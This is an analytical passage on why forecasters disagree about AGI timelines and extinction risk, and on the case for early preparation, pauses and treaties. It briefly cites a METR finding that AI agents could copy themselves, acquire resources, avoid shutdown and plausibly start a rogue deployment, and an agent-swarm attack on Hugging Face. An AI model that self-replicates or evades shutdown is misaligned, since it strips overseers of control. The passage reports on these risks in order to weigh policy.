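If forecasters disagreed only because they had heard different arguments, discussion should bring their forecasts closer together. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tested this in a four-month tournament with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various subjects. The institute rewarded participants for accuracy and for explanations that helped others forecast more accurately. Hadshar and the institute later described the results on AI timelines.

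The superforecasters and experts remained far apart, and they disagreed more about AI than about any other subject. Both groups forecast when a single system would pass a long Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems and quickly learn a difficult Atari game. The superforecasters' median was 2060 and the experts' was 2046. The median superforecaster put the risk of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at about 0.4%, while specialists in AI put it at about 3%.

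The teams' written explanations suggest one reason for the disagreement. Those expecting AGI soon assumed the rapid progress of the previous few years would continue, while those expecting it later stressed that researchers had been making overoptimistic predictions for about 75 years, and some believed that existing methods would not be enough. ChatGPT appeared a month after the tournament closed, so these dates are now mainly of historical interest.

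Even superforecasters, as a group, gave answers that are hard to reconcile. Their median forecast put the chance that Nick Bostrom would say AGI existed by 2050 at about 21%. In a survey after the tournament, they gave a 13% chance by 2070 of AI that could cheaply replace all human labour or change the world as profoundly. The second standard is higher, but it allowed 20 more years. Only about 30 superforecasters answered the first question, compared with 78 for the second.

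In 2023 the institute tried a more intensive method, bringing together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk to find the questions that best explained their disagreement. By the end, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Neither group had moved much towards the other.

Timing explained little of this gap, because both groups thought very powerful AI was about 90% likely by 2100. The sceptics expected its effects to take longer and people to respond to problems as they arose. The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer, with the sceptics giving a 30% chance and the concerned group a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery.

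The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the most useful was a finding by METR or a similar group that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, they expected that learning whether this had happened would narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only one point. METR's finding in 2026 that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment is close to this, but starting one is much easier than keeping it running while people try to stop it.

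These results suggest that much of the disagreement comes from general beliefs about how quickly the world changes and how well people cope. Such beliefs are hard to test in a few years. But the sample was small, and the institute chose people because they disagreed, so ordinary researchers may be easier to persuade.

Unfamiliarity with the arguments may matter more among those researchers. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that they broadly viewed AI either as a controllable tool or as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. Experts who know the term may still reject the argument, but those who have never encountered the argument can hardly have rejected it for good reasons.

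Estimates from the 59 AI safety leaders also suggest that AGI's timing and its danger are separate questions. Their median estimate for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. Those who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences in dates account for about 6% (0.25 squared) of the variation in their risk estimates.

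### Selection, incentives and copying

A survey of AI safety leaders will tend to produce early dates, because people who think AGI is a century away rarely build a career on preventing an AI catastrophe. Metaculus users who forecast AGI are probably unusually interested in it too. Surveying researchers from across the field reduces this problem, but publishing a good paper on one kind of algorithm does not make someone good at predicting the whole field. Superforecasters have proved their skill at predicting elections and wars months or a few years ahead, but their results on AI suggest that the skill does not transfer fully.

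The heads of AI companies know the most about unreleased systems, but they also have the strongest reason to exaggerate, since impressive forecasts help them raise money. Forecasts can also affect when AGI arrives. Investors who believe it is near will pay for more data centres, which could bring it nearer, while governments that believe the same forecast may slow development down. For a date such as 2050, ordinary forecasters have little to gain from accuracy because any reward would come decades later.

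Sarma and colleagues find it significant that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. They acknowledge weaknesses in every method but treat the methods as independent, even though forecasters read one another's work. One team in the 2022 tournament cited forecasts from Metaculus, Kurzweil and Ajeya Cotra among the stronger arguments for an early date. In August 2026, Kokotajlo used a longer doubling time for uplift than the survey data implied, partly because he deferred to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt. Mowshowitz describes many people revising their timelines in November in response to a single METR report.

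Copying can make each person more accurate while making their agreement less informative. If the errors of *n* forecasters have an average correlation of ρ, averaging their forecasts is only as good as averaging

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 100 forecasters and a correlation of 0.3, that is about 3. With 1,000 forecasters it is still about 3. Nobody knows the true correlation for AI timelines, but shared sources and shared assumptions must make it well above zero. Adding more names to a list of people who expect superintelligence soon, or of people who do not, therefore counts for less than a new kind of evidence.

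Questioning the same people repeatedly can at least show how they react to evidence. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Experts who answered both times raised their average from 7.86 to 8.06, and superforecasters raised theirs from 7.50 to 7.89. These changes are small, given that AI had beaten many of their forecasts in those nine months. A benchmark result need not change anyone's view of AI's importance in 2040, but the panel's record suggests that its members may be updating too slowly.

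## Why a danger of uncertain date is treated as a present one

Nobody knows when superintelligence will arrive, but many people treat it as a present problem because preparing for it may take years and a failure could be permanent. Anyone who waits until the danger is obvious may start too late. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is near can still accept this argument, but it depends on early preparation being useful, which critics have good reason to question.

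### Russell's aliens and Ng's Mars

In a 2014 newspaper article, Stuart Russell and three physicists, including Stephen Hawking, imagined a superior alien civilisation sending a message that it would reach us in a few decades. We would be unlikely to tell the aliens to call when they arrived and then do nothing, but the four thought people were responding to AI in roughly that way. The lack of an exact date would not make the message less alarming.

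Andrew Ng, a leading AI researcher then at the Chinese company Baidu, said in 2015 that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Russell later replied that AI research was more like a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe there.

Russell's comparison makes the danger look more certain than it is. A message from aliens would be strong evidence that they were coming whatever we did, whereas people have to build a superintelligence and could decide not to. Ng's comparison is less apt in one respect now that several companies are openly trying to build superintelligence. But he had a point that preparing too early may not help, since someone who tried to plan housing for Mars today would know too little about the future colonists to do much good.

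Similarly, Dario Amodei, who now wants AI companies to slow down, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, and considers today's models far more informative. If he is right, some safety research was hard to do early, but this is much less true of work on laws, treaties and inspection equipment.

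### Why preparation has to start early

Governments usually move slowly. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and ChatGPT appeared before the law came into force in August 2024. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. He notes that AI could hardly program four years earlier and now writes most of the code at leading AI companies.

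Nobody knows how long the technical work would take. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years.

Progress could also be much faster near the level of human experts than it was before. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) give the example of the board game Go, in which AI went from never beating a professional to never losing to one in about a year. (AlphaGo did lose one of its five games against the champion Lee Sedol during that period.) Progress at running a company or a country would probably be less abrupt, because Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, which let a program practise against itself millions of times. Still, a government that waited for AI to reach the level of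 human experts before drafting a law might have very little time left.

### The chance of being unprepared under three forecasts

Suppose preparation takes five years. To see how much the forecast matters, assume that dangerous AI is equally likely to arrive in each year that it has not yet arrived. If *m* is the median wait in years, the chance that it arrives within *t* years is

1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*).

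The table uses three medians close to forecasts by the AI Futures Project (late 2028), Toby Ord (2038) and the LEAP experts (the late 2050s). These forecasts are for different events, so the rows are only illustrations. The last column assumes that governments start preparing now and also delay the arrival by three years.

| Median wait | Start now | Start in five years | Start now and delay arrival by three years |
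|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 82% | 97% | 50% |
| 12 years | 25% | 44% | 11% |
| 32 years | 10% | 19% | 4% |

Starting to prepare now instead of in five years helps most under the middle forecast, where it cuts the chance of being unprepared by 19 percentage points. It helps somewhat less under the near forecast, because dangerous AI will probably arrive before the work is finished either way. Delaying its arrival helps far more in that case, cutting the chance by 32 points. This is one reason people who expect dangerous AI soon tend to ask for a pause, while those who expect it later put more emphasis on research and institutions.

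Even under the late forecast, there is a one in ten chance of being unprepared. That figure may be too high, for two reasons. Someone who believes that AI needs a new idea could reasonably think that almost none of the danger falls in the next five years. The formula also gives a 25% chance by 2039, while the LEAP experts' answers imply about 20%.

### How much a small probability matters

If being unprepared carried a 5% chance of killing everyone, then under the late forecast, starting now instead of in five years would lower the risk of extinction by about 0.45 percentage points. With 8.3 billion people alive, that would save about 37 million lives on average, not counting future generations.

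The mathematician Timothy Gowers makes a similar calculation in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). If mathematicians could lower the risk of extinction by 0.1%, he writes, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. In September he joined the scientific advisory panel of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which Jacob Tsimerman founded after winning a Fields Medal and leaving mathematical research. Gowers says he joined because he didn't know how worried he ought to be.

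One objection is that this kind of reasoning can justify anything. Suppose a stranger demands your wallet and threatens to kill a trillion people by magic if you refuse. If there is even a one-in-a-billion chance that the threat is real, handing over the wallet saves 1,000 lives on average. Most people would rightly refuse. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging.

Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are much larger than one in a billion. Even the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project put the probability at 0.12% by 2100, roughly one in 800. But a large danger does not make every response to it worthwhile. Gowers assumes the reduction of 0.1% for the sake of argument, and nobody has measured it. If a pause seemed equally likely to prevent a disaster and to hand the lead to a more reckless developer, multiplying by eight billion would not tell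 us whether to pause. The calculation therefore supports safety research more clearly than it supports drastic measures, because safety research seldom does much harm if it fails.

### What delay would cost

Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Suppose that advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year. Each year of delay would then result in six million more deaths. Counting only people alive now, a one-year delay would be justified if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.07 percentage points, and a 14-year delay if it cut the risk by more than about one percentage point. These are low thresholds for anyone who puts the risk at 5% or more and thinks delay would reduce it substantially. Someone who puts the whole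 risk at 0.12% could accept a delay of only a year or so.

A temporary delay might become permanent, though. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that rapid progress depends on investors' enthusiasm, which would be hard to revive after a pause, and that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, disagrees. She thinks that regulating AI too much would do very little harm compared with regulating it too little, and that people are unlikely to forget about a technology if it really is so valuable. She compares the worry about permanent delay to a person on fire refusing to have the flames put out in case they never get warm again.

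Grace is more convincing about a pause of a few years than about one with no stated end. Investors could lose interest for a decade, but companies would still know how to build the models and would have a strong reason to try again. A ban with vague conditions for lifting it could last much longer.

### Early rules and concentrated power

Rules written too early may fit the wrong technology. The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act mostly sorted AI systems by their intended use, and legislators later had to add provisions for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT. Lawfare similarly criticizes many American bills because their definitions may not cover future models, and it discusses the danger of burdening smaller companies. In a passage Lockwood quotes, Amodei warns that overly prescriptive laws could produce "safety theater", tests that waste time without making anyone safer.

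These are good reasons to avoid detailed technical requirements and to let regulators revise the rules, but weaker reasons to delay regulation. A duty to report serious incidents, for example, would remain useful even if the next generation of AI worked quite differently.

The objection that regulation concentrates power is harder to answer. A government that licenses a few companies to build advanced AI protects them from competition, and if it controls the supply of chips, it gains power that a future leader could abuse. But an unregulated race could also concentrate power, since the winner alone might control superintelligent systems. The better policies are therefore those that outsiders can check, for example through inspections by rival countries and public reports.

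### Whether distant dangers distract from present ones

Critics also worry that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three online experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. According to DIZH, a digitalisation initiative in Zurich, more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain took part. Some read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its present harms or its benefits.

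The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but did not noticeably reduce their concern about present harms, which remained higher. This is good evidence against the simplest form of the objection, that worrying about one danger makes people worry less about the other. It is weaker evidence about legislators and funders, who have to divide limited time and money. A parliamentary committee that holds ten hearings a year can't give five to superintelligence without dropping something else.

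In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue that warnings of extinction have not led to sustained public action. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health.

### Irving's call for a pause

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, wants to pause AI development now. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, an essay for Time, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50% and expects our actions over the next two to ten years to decide the outcome. In a June interview, *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives*, he expects superintelligence in roughly two to three years.

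Irving says the 50% figure is imprecise and reflects several basic disputes that remain unresolved. Unresolved disputes do not necessarily imply even odds. If three independent disputes each had a 50% chance of turning out badly, the risk of disaster would be 12.5% if all three had to turn out badly and 87.5% if any one were enough. But Irving mainly claims that nobody will settle these disputes before it is too late to change course, which would be a strong reason to act even if the risk were 12.5%.

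### Amodei's call to slow down

On 12 September, Amodei called for companies to slow down without stopping. His two reasons were the attack on Hugging Face and the growing role of AI in building AI. He worried that within 6–12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over computers across the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

He proposed three steps. First, AI companies would give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) reports that over 1,000 AI workers had petitioned the US government for regulation and that Sam Altman of OpenAI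 supported a voluntary slowdown.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. He suggests that a company should have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait.

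Lifland welcomes the idea but estimates that even the longer period would delay a superhuman AI researcher by only about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The 14-day version would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. These estimates come from the AI Futures Project's uncertain model, but if they are even roughly right, the waiting period would provide much less than the year or two Amodei wants. To gain that much time, a regulator would have to lengthen it considerably or combine it with other limits.

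### The *AI 2040* plan

In July the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race and delay superintelligence until 2040. *AI 2040* recommends this "Plan A" but does not predict it. It assumes that companies will probably build smarter-than-human AI within one to ten years. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without the agreement.

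Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote a small part of the scenario, explains how it would work. The two countries would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, track down an estimated 98.5% of existing ones and move them to data centres that each side could inspect. The monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare. Companies could keep training and selling AI below a limit that rose at the same time in both countries. In the mid-2030s they would pause at the level of the best human experts and use those systems, under heavy guard, to work on alignment.

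There are also limits to how long the plan could delay a dangerous system. Arms control treaties often collapse, and a country that had hidden 1.5% of its chips might build such a system after somewhat more than a decade. Better chips and algorithms would eventually let much smaller groups build one too, and preventing that entirely could require measures that looked authoritarian.

The plan's dates are already a problem for its authors, who in November forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, two years before the agreement in their story. Lifland now wants to pause AI R&D as soon as possible and negotiate with China afterwards. If negotiations failed and China was determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China.

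### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to take decades to transform society, recommend policies that build resilience. These include incident reporting, whistleblower protection, early warning systems, more technical expertise in government, and help for defenders, such as software companies that use AI to find security flaws. Most of these policies would also be useful if superintelligence arrived soon, and governments could adopt them without first agreeing on a date.

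Other parts of their programme do depend on the forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor favour competition and the release of models that anyone can download, so that society does not rely on a few powerful companies. They acknowledge that such policies could make a superintelligence harder to control. A government cannot recall a model once thousands of people have copied it. If superintelligence might arrive soon, it makes sense to adopt the shared measures now and be much more cautious about releasing the most capable models.
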